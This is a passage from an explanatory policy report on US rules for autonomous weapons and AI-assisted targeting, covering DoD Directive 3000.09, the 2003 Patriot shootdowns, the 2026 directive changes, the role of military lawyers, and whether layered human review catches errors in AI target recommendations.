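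The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion seems to cover Maven when it only recommends targets. A program that ranks four hundred trucks for a commander can therefore be used without the senior review, even though it can influence many more attacks than the drone.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense may waive the review at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. As written, the waiver covers the senior review but not the separate requirements for testing and a legal review. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Pentagon must also notify Congress of changes to the directive within 30 days and report annually until 2029 on which lethal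 autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. Members of Congress can object when notified, but notification does not give them the power to veto.

The public knows little about how the senior review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of unanswered questions about it. Outsiders do not know how many weapons the officials have rejected or sent back for changes, so they cannot tell whether the review is demanding or a formality.

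### Human judgement without a human in the loop

According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive does not require a person to select each target, though people often describe it as a rule that a human must be "in the loop". US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and "human judgment over the use of force" means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

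Commanders could exercise that judgement by choosing the road, the two hours and the profile, provided that they understood how the drone worked and how it could fail. They must also use it with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The exemptions for defensive weapons require an operator to supervise the weapon, but nobody has to watch the drone if the officials judge its design and safeguards sufficient and approve it for unsupervised use.

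The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the situation. This makes some sense, since a ship's crew facing twenty missiles at once may have no time to approve each shot, and almost anything approaching at that speed is a threat. On a road near a village, an operator has more time to look but many more ways to make a mistake. But a flexible standard also makes it hard to show that any weapon has failed it, because the same officials decide how much judgement is appropriate for the drone and whether the drone allows that much.

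### Legal reviews of new weapons

Lawyers review new weapons separately from the attacks that commanders later make with them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its own rules require legal reviews of new weapons.

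A reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a military objective. For a rifle, the answers hardly depend on where a soldier uses it. An autonomous drone, however, may be able to tell truck-mounted launchers from other trucks in a desert but not in a city full of cranes and fire engines, so a reviewer might approve it only for some surroundings. Those limits protect people only if the commander who plans the mission knows about them. A favourable review does not establish that a particular attack will be proportionate, because the reviewer cannot know who will be standing beside a truck several years later.

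### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Advance approval failed badly in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine years before the first version of the directive. The American Patriot air-defence system tracks aircraft and missiles and uses software to classify them. Its crew can order each launch or set the system to an automatic mode, in which it fires unless they stop it.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence.

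A person therefore approved that launch shortly before it happened, but other people had shaped the decision long before. The inquiry found that the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, were too broad. The army had also trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

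On 2 April, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, who worked on the 2012 directive at the Pentagon, the system wrongly reported an incoming ballistic missile, and a headquarters ordered the crew to ready their launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. By this account, people had approved automatic fire against ballistic missiles and then gave an order whose effect they seem not to have foreseen, but nobody approved an attack on that aircraft.

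Automatic fire against missiles made some sense because a crew may have only seconds to stop one. The mistake was partly a poor forecast of what the system would encounter. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles. If all those flights had passed a Patriot battery, and the software had mistaken only one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms. Even a very low error rate per aircraft can be dangerous when many friendly aircraft are flying.

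The Tornado case also suggests that a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard. The crew could have refused, but they had little time and little information beyond the software's classification. In the F/A-18 case, a person required to approve the launch might have noticed the mistake, but only with another source of information, such as a link to a controller who knew where the friendly aircraft were.

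Under the 2023 directive, an operator-supervised battery defending a base against missiles would probably be exempt from the senior review, but it would still need realistic testing and a legal review. The exemption is reasonable for a familiar type of weapon with a narrow purpose, although the Patriot was already familiar when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Whether a commander may lawfully decide in advance

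Those who think advance approval can be lawful start from the fact that the law of war imposes its duties on people. Additional Protocol I addresses those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and does not specify how soon before impact they must decide. Gunners have long fired at places they could not see, and submarine crews have launched torpedoes that home in on ships. On this view, the commander, rather than the drone, has to understand proportionality, and can judge it from the traffic on the road, the drone's error rate, the size of its warhead and the value of the launchers. If the expected harm is excessive, the commander must change the limits or not launch the drone.

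The US government argued in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated identification and targeting could make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less risky for civilians. That could be true of a well-tested weapon, especially compared with unguided shells, but it has to be shown for each weapon and each kind of place where it would be used.

Critics object that the law requires a judgement about the actual target in the circumstances at the time. An hour after the drone takes off, the launcher's crew might abandon it, or a school bus might break down beside it, but the launcher would still match the profile. An operator with a video feed might call off the attack, as the duty of precaution would require. Without the feed, nobody would know that the situation had changed. The directive's requirement that a weapon stay within its intended time and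 area would not prevent the attack, since the bus is inside the area and the two hours are not over. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, partly because they doubt that such weapons can comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the attack. If activating the drone begins a single attack, the commander can weigh all the harm expected on the road against the advantage of destroying the launchers found there. If each strike is a separate attack, nobody has weighed the harm from the strike beside the bus, because the commander has considered only an average over many possible strikes. The treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which does not clearly support either reading.

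The case for approving an attack in advance is strongest when seeing the target would almost never change the decision, as with a weapon that intercepts missiles over an empty stretch of sea. It weakens as the area grows, the weapon operates for longer and more civilians pass through. A commander might lawfully approve the drone for ten minutes on a closed military road but not for two hours on a road through a village, even though the officials in Washington had approved it for both.

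### The changes of 2026

On 5 June 2026, Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a yearly review of it. The update is to ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control. This definition implies that AI cannot be part of the chain, but it does not specify when a person must decide. A commander who approved the drone's two-hour mission would seem to satisfy the definition. The phrase "chain of command" may also concern companies more than weapons. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that US forces depend on, and it followed the Pentagon's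 dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum also places accountability for AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

A week later, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Pete Hegseth about the dangers of a hasty rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026). One of his six questions was how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

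The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the 2023 directive was still the latest public version on 4 December 2026. The Pentagon has meanwhile moved quickly to set up a command for these weapons. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and to have the command operating by October 2027.

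The Pentagon had also revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the new version, which is unclassified but unpublished. The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A chapter on the future contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere it warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but provides none.

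The doctrine describes a future that the Pentagon expects or wants, and does not authorise any particular weapon. Under the 2023 directive, the three officials would still have to approve an autonomous weapon, unless it was exempt or had a waiver. At present, an attack does not happen until someone agrees to it. But if people normally monitor attacks instead of approving them, someone will have to notice a bad attack in time to stop it.

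Congress may put some of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would make the senior review a legal requirement, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon could no longer drop the review by rewriting its own policy. The bill would also require ways for operators to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central register of failures and near misses. Those records would help investigators establish whether the weapon, the profile or the limits caused a bad attack.

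The committee's bill would forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets. It generally supports autonomy in conventional weapons and urges the Pentagon to make the most of it. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive, but would leave it more freedom over the contents. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, it was still uncertain in October whether the final act would include the Senate's separate plan for an autonomous systems command.

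Both the current directive and the Senate bill depend on people to test and monitor weapons. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. In a report of 14 October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found weaknesses in the staff and procedures for "responsible AI". The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Under the directive, reviewers are to check a weapon's use of AI against that plan.

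The GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which included tools to identify targets and support tactical decisions. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. This could be a good sign, since teams have to find risks before they can reduce them. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, which are nonbinding guidelines.

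The survey does not show that anyone broke the directive, because not all ten projects were weapons and some were at an early stage. But three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The Pentagon would have to settle that question before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs the senior review. A commander who approves the drone's use on a road for two hours relies on someone having noticed if it has begun to mistake cranes for launchers.

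## What judge advocates advise and what commanders decide

Before sending an autonomous drone along a road for two hours, a commander will normally ask a judge advocate about the plan. The judge advocate may consider the plan's limits lawful, or may want the drone kept away from a village at noon, but the commander decides. American officers say "JAGs advise; commanders decide", using JAG to mean a judge advocate. Baker, Altenburg and colleagues (2025), a former military appeals judge and three retired military lawyers, write in their primer *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* that commanders may choose only among "lawfully available options". Commanders have no authority to order an unlawful attack, even if a lawyer has wrongly called it lawful. They remain accountable for what their units do, whatever advice they received.

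### The legal basis

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to have lawyers ready to advise commanders "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level". It defines neither phrase, and it gives the advisers no power to stop an attack.

The United States has not joined the protocol, so Article 82 does not bind it as a treaty obligation. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the Article 82 duty part of customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Baker and colleagues describe the United States as bound by the customary rules it recognises, so whether this duty binds it depends partly on the US government's own view.

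In practice, American commanders have lawyers because Pentagon policy requires it. After US troops killed more than 300 civilians at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, Army investigators named poor training in the law of war as one cause, and the Pentagon set up its Law of War Program. The program's 2020 directive calls for qualified legal advisers at all levels of command. US forces must obey the directive, but a defence secretary can rewrite it. In *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers*, a paper for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, West (2026) argues that Congress should write the program's main duties into law.

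Title 10 of the US Code already bars Defense Department officers and employees from interfering with the ability of a service's top lawyer to give its leaders independent legal advice. The Navy's statute, which West quotes, extends this protection to judge advocates who advise commanders in military units, and the other services have parallel provisions. Only Congress can change these statutes, but they do not oblige a commander to ask for legal advice or to follow it. On a plain reading, they also do not cover the President, who is not an officer or employee of the department.

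The rules that judge advocates advise on bind the United States more firmly than Article 82 does. The United States is a party to the 1949 Geneva Conventions and the 1907 Hague Conventions, and Congress has made many violations of them crimes under American law. A judge advocate who calls an attack unlawful may therefore be warning the commander that it could lead to prosecution in an American court as well as breach a treaty.

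### Before, during and after a strike

Judge advocates do much of their work long before an attack. In the example of the rocket workshop across the street from a block of flats, a colonel may attack only if staff expect no civilian deaths. Judge advocates would have helped to draft the rules of engagement that set this limit, though commanders decided what the rules should be. Admiral John Richardson, a former head of the US Navy, said that when he commanded the submarine force, judge advocates were central to updating its rules of engagement for new threats. He was speaking on a panel held by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS's *Judge Advocates General* (2025) is the transcript).

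If planners nominate the workshop for deliberate attack, a judge advocate reviews its file and asks whether the evidence shows that the enemy assembles rockets there, whether a smaller bomb would be enough, and how old the information is about who lives in the flats. Huntley, the former Navy judge advocate, says that lawyers sit on the targeting board with intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, planners and weather experts. The commander then approves the ranked target list, the no-strike list and a list of targets under special restrictions.

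In dynamic targeting, the judge advocate works in the strike cell and has much less time. Suppose the colonel sees rockets leaving the workshop and wants to use the large bomb at once. Staff estimate four civilian deaths, so the judge advocate says that the strike exceeds the colonel's authority and the major general must decide. The judge advocate has not called the strike unlawful, and the general may well approve it. If software nominated the workshop, the judge advocate may also ask what the nomination was based on.

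Craig Jones, writing for the Lieber Institute, reports that lawyers called themselves "fact happy" about planned targets, meaning they trusted the intelligence, but often admitted to serious gaps in what they knew about dynamic targets. Some had taken calls in the middle of the night and given split-second advice on very little information, and they learned to put their conclusion first.

After a strike, judge advocates help assess what happened and investigate possible violations. Under the Law of War Program, troops who learn of a suspected violation must report it. They normally do so through the chain of command, but they can also go to a judge advocate, which is useful if their commander is the suspect. Huntley notes that outside reports on American airstrikes all found fault with how the military investigated and reported claims of civilian casualties.

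### Advice, concurrence, approval and veto

People often say that a lawyer "approved" or "cleared" a strike, which can mean several different things.

| | What it is | Who gives or holds it | If it is missing or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | An opinion on what is lawful or wise | Judge advocate | The commander can still approve the attack |
| Concurrence | Agreement that a procedure requires before a case moves on | Whichever staff the procedure names | The case waits until they agree or someone waives the requirement |
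| Approval | The decision that permits an attack | Commander with engagement authority | The attack may not go ahead |
| Veto | A power to block an attack that the approver cannot override | For example, a coalition member's red card holder | That country's aircraft do not take part |

American judge advocates give advice, but a commander's procedures can also require a judge advocate's concurrence, as with the table tennis paddles in the Baghdad task force. If the commander there set that requirement himself, he could presumably have dropped it, even though a red paddle looked like a veto. A coalition commander cannot remove a red card holder's veto, because it comes from another government.

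Jones documents a fatal strike in Afghanistan that a commander launched against legal advice. The legal adviser said he had made it "crystal clear" that the commander should not attack a convoy, because nobody had positively identified it as a target and there were children present. The commander went ahead, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians. He had received the lawyer's advice but evidently not his concurrence, and his own approval was enough to launch the attack, though not to make it lawful. The adviser had no veto, so he could at most have appealed to a higher headquarters, if there was time, and reported the strike afterwards.

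Commanders are sometimes right to reject legal advice. Lawyers make mistakes, and the law leaves the judgement about proportionality to whoever decides on the attack. If a judge advocate considers four expected deaths excessive, but the commander has good reason to think that the rockets would kill dozens of people that night, the commander may lawfully disagree. The Afghan case was different because the adviser's objection was mainly about facts, and more time or another look at the vehicles might have settled it. A lawyer interviewed by Federal News Network (2026) said that commanders can override their attorneys but risk legal liability if they do.

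Now suppose a small bomb would destroy the workshop without harming anyone, but the building belongs to the cousin of a local leader who is about to change sides. The judge advocate might call the strike lawful and still recommend waiting a week. Baker and colleagues call such advice "legal policy", as distinct from what the law requires. They mention "the Washington Post test", which presumably means asking how a decision would look in the newspaper. The commander can ignore this advice without breaking any law, and a political adviser may judge the matter better than a lawyer.

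A commander who confuses legal advice with a lawyer's opinion about what is wise may take "I wouldn't" as a legal prohibition and give up a useful attack, or may dismiss a real prohibition as excessive caution. After Vietnam, according to Jones, many veterans thought that the law of war had restricted how they could fight and helped to lose the war. Military lawyers replied that many of the restrictions had been political, and told commanders that the law allowed things the commanders had assumed were illegal.

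### Commanders who want permission

Jones interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel, mostly from the United States and Israel. Advisers from both countries repeatedly told him that commanders asked them yes-or-no questions such as "can we go ahead?" One lawyer thought his advice had an "almost divine power" to make commanders hesitate or depart from their intuition. A senior US Air Force lawyer felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer" because commanders came to him for moral absolution as well as legal advice.

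If a commander never attacks when the lawyer says no, the lawyer has a veto in practice. A yes can be more dangerous, because the commander may take it to mean that the strike is right when the lawyer meant only that the law does not forbid it, and then nobody asks whether destroying the target is worth the harm.

The interviews cannot show how common this is. Lawyers may best remember the occasions when their advice mattered, and Jones's article gives no count of how often commanders followed or rejected it. But he heard similar accounts from two armed forces, which suggests that the habit is not unique to American military culture.

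This influence is fairly new. Howard Brundage, an Army judge advocate in the Second World War, recalled that lawyers were "far down the line from the man who pulled the trigger". In Vietnam, officers chose air targets in rooms that were locked to lawyers. Lawyers first vetted air targets systematically in the Gulf War of 1990–91. One lawyer told Jones that he had since advised on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone.

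Lawyers' involvement also depends a good deal on the commander. During the Gulf War, a prominent air force planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting cell after what Jones calls a clash of personalities. More recently, some commanders kept a lawyer beside them day and night, while others preferred to reach one by pager. Lawyers also missed decisions because they were in the shower or on the far side of the base. At Al Udeid, the American air operations centre in Qatar, the military moved the lawyers' quarters so they could reach the operations floor within minutes.

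Many of the lawyers stressed the importance of getting along with commanders, which creates a temptation to agree with them. At the CNAS panel, James McPherson, a former Judge Advocate General of the Navy, described how instructors taught new advisers to say no. The lawyer asks what the commander wants to achieve, then looks for a lawful way to do it. McPherson found that this nearly always worked, and that the few flat refusals usually concerned how to spend money. He also thought a commander would accept a refusal more readily on day 100 than on day one. Richardson, who had been told no by lawyers, said that a late refusal frustrated him but usually meant he had brought his lawyer into the planning too late.

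This method suits a planned attack, where the staff can change the weapon or the timing. It would have helped less with the Afghan convoy, where the only lawful course was to hold fire until someone knew who was in the vehicles. James Baker, the judge who co-wrote the primer, told the same panel that a lawyer who never says no may not be doing the job, though it may also mean the planners are not trying hard enough. Judge advocates have some protection that comes from outside the military, because each belongs to a state or territorial bar whose professional rules still apply in uniform.

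### Legal advisers in Britain and Israel

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 82 binds it as treaty law. Its uniformed lawyers, like American ones, advise commanders and do not approve attacks. But in a coalition operations centre, a British lawyer may be advising the British red card holder, who has a veto. The most sensitive cases go to ministers and their lawyers. In August 2015 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, authorised the drone strike in Syria that killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, after the government had consulted the Attorney General, its chief legal adviser.

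Israel has not joined the protocol, but on paper its military lawyers have a stronger position than American ones. They answer to the Military Advocate General, the head of their corps, rather than to the commanders they advise, and the Israeli government has described the Advocate General's legal opinions as binding on the armed forces. An opinion that an attack is unlawful would therefore be close to a veto. A former Israeli military lawyer told Jones that a lawyer in an operational planning meeting was "unheard of" in the 1990s, but that the military now "cannot move without them".

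A binding opinion protects civilians only if commanders ask for it in time, the facts behind it are right and the lawyers interpret the law soundly. Jones published his findings in 2021, so they cannot show how Israeli lawyers influenced attacks in the Gaza war that began in 2023.

### The dispute over independence

In February 2025, a few weeks after becoming defence secretary, Pete Hegseth fired top lawyers of the armed services, calling them "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". Defense One reports that he fired the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force legal corps. West lists only the Army and Air Force heads, because the Navy's had retired early and an acting successor held the post. In March, Hegseth commissioned his personal lawyer into the Navy's legal corps.

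None of the dismissed officers worked in a strike cell. The judges advocate general belong to the administrative side of the military, which recruits, trains and equips forces, and they do not advise commanders in the field. Each combatant commander has a separate staff judge advocate for that, so the dismissals took no lawyer out of the approval chain. West argues that the dismissals still did harm, because they were a warning to every judge advocate that unwelcome advice can end a career. Hegseth's "roadblocks" remark makes this fear more reasonable than it would be if the dismissals had gone unexplained. West cites no case of a judge advocate softening advice on a strike as a result, but such cases would be hard to find because there is no record of the objections lawyers decide not to raise.

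The services' new top lawyers also ranked lower, with two stars instead of three. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several of their predecessors warned against the torture of detainees, but as two-star officers they were often too junior to attend important meetings. Congress raised the posts to three stars in 2008. It dropped the requirement in the defence act for 2017, though the services kept the higher rank until 2025.

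The Pentagon has lent judge advocates to other parts of the government. In August 2025, Hegseth authorised up to 600 of them to serve as temporary immigration judges, and others went to work as civilian prosecutors. Dozens actually moved, according to Novelly (2026), in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs in civilian roles*. One who was sent to Minnesota received nearly 130 cases in a month, although he had never practised in federal court. In February 2026 a judge held him in contempt because the government had not obeyed court orders.

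Hegseth then ordered a review of the military's legal offices, partly on the ground that too much civilian work had pulled judge advocates away from advising commanders in places "where seconds and minutes count" (quoted in Stars and Stripes, 2026). His order of 11 March, *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions to Enhance Legal Support* (Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, 2026), cites duplicated effort and unclear lines of responsibility. It recommends leaving military justice, operations and the law of armed conflict to judge advocates, and moving work such as patents, property and most contracts to civilian lawyers. Any changes must preserve the judge advocates' statutory independence. The order even allows service secretaries to recommend their top lawyers for three-star rank again.

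In principle, such a division could give commanders more legal help with targeting. West objects that the Pentagon was doing the opposite of what it recommended, since the same order assigns federal court cases and dealings with the Justice Department to civilians. The lawyer interviewed by Federal News Network suspected that senior leaders wanted "yes" men, and warned that the services could use the review to shrink their legal corps. Hegseth applied a test that has little to do with legality, with Joint Base San Antonio quoting him as saying that everything in the review would be measured by whether it made the forces "more lethal".

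The services had 45 days to report and six months to make changes. The reporting deadline passed without public results, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In May, Hegseth announced a second, continuing review of the whole military legal system by a panel under the Pentagon's general counsel, Earl Matthews. The panel reports to Hegseth. The year before, he had disbanded an independent panel of 13 experts that reported to Congress (Military Times, *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system*, 2026). The Pentagon said in a statement carried by Deseret News that the new review is "not about tearing anything down" and will modernise the system.

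Parts of that system do need repair. Ira Rushing, a judge advocate in the Mississippi National Guard, told Military Times that boards reviewing discharges take a year and those correcting service records take nearly two. But clearing these backlogs would not help a commander approve a strike faster. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and judge advocate, said that Hegseth "has offered no evidence" that lawyers obstruct quick decisions on the battlefield. When a lawyer tells a colonel to ask the general, the lawyer is pointing out a limit that a superior set and can change. Weakening the lawyer's position would make the colonel less likely to hear about that limit, without giving the colonel any more authority.

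Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced his retirement in July 2026, nearly a year early, citing family reasons. The chairman, Dan Caine, praised his work. Rutledge's *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* places Widmar's departure in a longer series of early exits by senior officers and lawyers, though that does not show that anyone forced him out.

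Congress has responded cautiously. The defence act for 2026 required the secretary to notify Congress, with a reason, within five days of removing a judge advocate general. *Pentagon’s use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed* (2026), from Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, reports that Republican lawmakers dropped a proposed limit on using judge advocates in civilian roles in June 2026, while the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill ordered the government's auditors to study the practice. By late October, Congress was considering a ban on firing military personnel without first going to lawmakers, according to a congressional staff member quoted in *Another shake up at Pentagon as top general is ousted* (Bowman, 2026).

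West would go further and allow the removal of a judge advocate general only for good cause. The case against this is that a defence secretary needs advisers he trusts, and voters can hold him responsible for choosing badly. That argument is weaker for the junior lawyer in a strike cell, who advises a colonel on the law and has no part in the secretary's policies. The five-day notice does not cover that lawyer. West also proposes giving the judges advocate general sole control over their subordinates' assignments and removals. This would protect the lawyer in the strike cell only if the judge advocate general could also say no without losing the job.

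## Whether legal review and further approvals catch an AI system's errors

A judge advocate can object only to what the file on a target reveals. Suppose software labels a furniture factory as a rocket workshop, and the file contains that label, a picture of the roof and a low estimate of civilian harm. The judge advocate will assess whether an attack on a rocket workshop would be proportionate, and so will a general who later reads the same file. To catch the mistake, one of them would need information that could show the label is false.

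### What a reviewer needs

For the factory, that information includes the intelligence behind the label and its date, why the software picked this building, and how often the software is wrong about rocket workshops. The reviewer also needs time to use this information.

The intelligence might be satellite pictures, an intercepted call or an informer's report. A summary that mentions three sources may not show that two of them were repeating the third. How quickly intelligence goes stale depends on the target. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* notes that modern artillery moves so readily that its last known position may no longer be a valid target when the shells arrive. A factory stays where it is, but its owners and its use can change without any difference visible from above.

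A reviewer who knows why the software recommended a target knows what to check. If it picked a factory because lorries arrive there at night, an analyst can find out whether they are delivering flour to the bakery next door. Many current AI systems cannot give such a reason. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe models that work like "black boxes", where it is hard to understand how an input led to an output. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, consider such models ill-suited to military decisions if nobody can question their reasoning. Even a program that cannot explain its recommendation can display the picture or message that raised a building's score, so that a person can check it.

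An error rate helps a reviewer only if it measures how often recommendations of this kind are wrong, and a claim that a model is "99 percent accurate" may not measure that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model examines 10,000 buildings, of which 20 are rocket workshops. It finds 19 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,980, or about 100. About 100 of the 119 buildings it recommends are therefore not workshops. A reviewer who had heard only the 99 percent figure might treat each recommendation as nearly proven instead of as a lead to investigate.

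An AI system's error rate in actual use is difficult to measure. Assaad and Dorsey think it is almost impossible to assemble test data that captures every aspect of a battlefield. They also point out that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that its operators later adapted it for targeting, so an error rate from the first use may not hold for the second. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that companies mostly test large language models in controlled, static settings. A commander can learn little from those tests about how the models perform in a hurried headquarters where junior staff defer to senior ones.

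Commanders partly decide how much time is available for review. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time to excuse missed precautions. Review also depends on staffing. *US Military Legal Doctrine and the Emerging Wartime Cyber Environment* describes an exercise in which a lawyer less than a year out of law school was the only attorney advising a corps operations centre for three weeks. A corps can have tens of thousands of troops, so a lawyer in that position has to choose which targets to question.

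Lawyers and senior commanders usually see a selection of the evidence. Alex Heit, an executive at the software company VISIMO, told Federal News Network that targeting packages are pages of images and slides. As he understood it, staff often discuss them around a PowerPoint presentation in an operations room. A judge advocate in a strike cell may also watch live video and can ask an analyst when a picture was taken. A general at a distant headquarters probably depends more on the briefing. Either may learn roughly why staff nominated the target, but public descriptions of strike cells do not mention approvers receiving an error rate for that type of target. Planned attacks leave the most time for questions, but the lawyers Jones interviewed tended to trust the intelligence in those cases.

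### Decisions made before the approver looks

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, find that software has become increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which are legally significant steps that come before anybody approves an attack. In their view, this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in those steps. They reject the common picture of decision-support software, in which a program offers help and a person then makes the decision. They trace how armed forces apply the duty of precaution within the joint targeting cycle, in which commanders set objectives, staff find and nominate targets, commanders approve attacks and analysts assess the results. They then examine Israel's reported use of AI since October 2023.

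Dorsey and Bo identify speed and scale, system errors and cognitive bias as dangers to oversight. They think the combination deserves particular attention. A system that is wrong one time in ten might do little harm if a sceptical analyst spends an hour on each recommendation, but a great deal if the analyst trusts it and spends only a minute. Their analysis rests on reports about one armed force in one war, so it is better evidence of how an approval chain could fail than of how often chains do.

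Some checks can be made early if the decisions they concern are made early. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates the stages at which an armed force can verify targets that software proposes. The force first decides which class of people or objects it may lawfully attack, such as the members of a particular armed group. It then decides which features to use to sort people into that class, and whether software, analysts or soldiers who meet them will do the sorting. The last two stages are the sorting and the search for the person or object. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage and that some precautions do not depend on the operator at the end.

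A lawyer can help a good deal at the start of this process. If a program's designers have counted traffic police as fighters, a judge advocate may catch the legal mistake and prevent thousands of bad recommendations. A lawyer may be less help in choosing the features the program uses. A phone that is often near militants may belong to a militant or to their doctor, and an intelligence analyst may know better than a lawyer how common the second case is. When a name reaches the strike cell, the lawyer can still ask what evidence supports it, but may be unable to tell that the software has confused two men.

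### Three reviewers, one summary

The usual argument for adding approvers is that each can catch errors the others missed. Suppose that each of three reviewers misses 20 percent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss does not make another's more likely, the chance that all three miss an error is 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Out of 1,000 bad recommendations, 8 would get past all three, compared with 200 for a single reviewer.

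Now suppose that all three reviewers read the same summary, and that half of the 1,000 errors cannot be seen in it. The furniture factory would be one of these if the summary left out the evidence that its use had changed. Nobody catches those 500 errors. One reviewer misses 100 of the other 500, so 600 get through, or 60 percent. Three reviewers miss only 4 of the visible errors, but 504 still get through, or 50.4 percent. The second and third reviewers together catch 96 errors that the first missed, but additional readers of the same summary could catch at most 4 more.

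A single reviewer with better information can catch more errors than this. If the reviewer opens the underlying intelligence and it reveals half of the errors that the summary hid, 750 of the 1,000 errors are visible. The reviewer misses 20 percent of those, or 150, as well as the 250 that are still hidden, so 400 get through.

| Who reviews, and what they see | Errors that get through, out of 1,000 |
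|---|---|
| One reviewer, every error visible | 200 |
| Three independent reviewers, every error visible | 8 |
| One reviewer, summary hides half the errors | 600 |
| Three reviewers, same summary | 504 |
| One reviewer, with intelligence that exposes half the hidden errors | 400 |

These percentages are invented, and the share of hidden errors is probably different in a strike cell with live video than in a headquarters with a slide. The calculation also favors the three reviewers, because it assumes that they miss visible errors independently. Some visible errors are hard for everyone to spot, and reviewers can influence one another. An approver who sees two earlier signatures may look less carefully. If less careful reviewers each missed 60 percent of the visible errors, the three together would miss 21.6 percent, slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

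Extra reviewers also reject more valid targets. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 5 percent of valid targets, independently of one another, and any one of them can stop an attack, together they reject about 14 percent.

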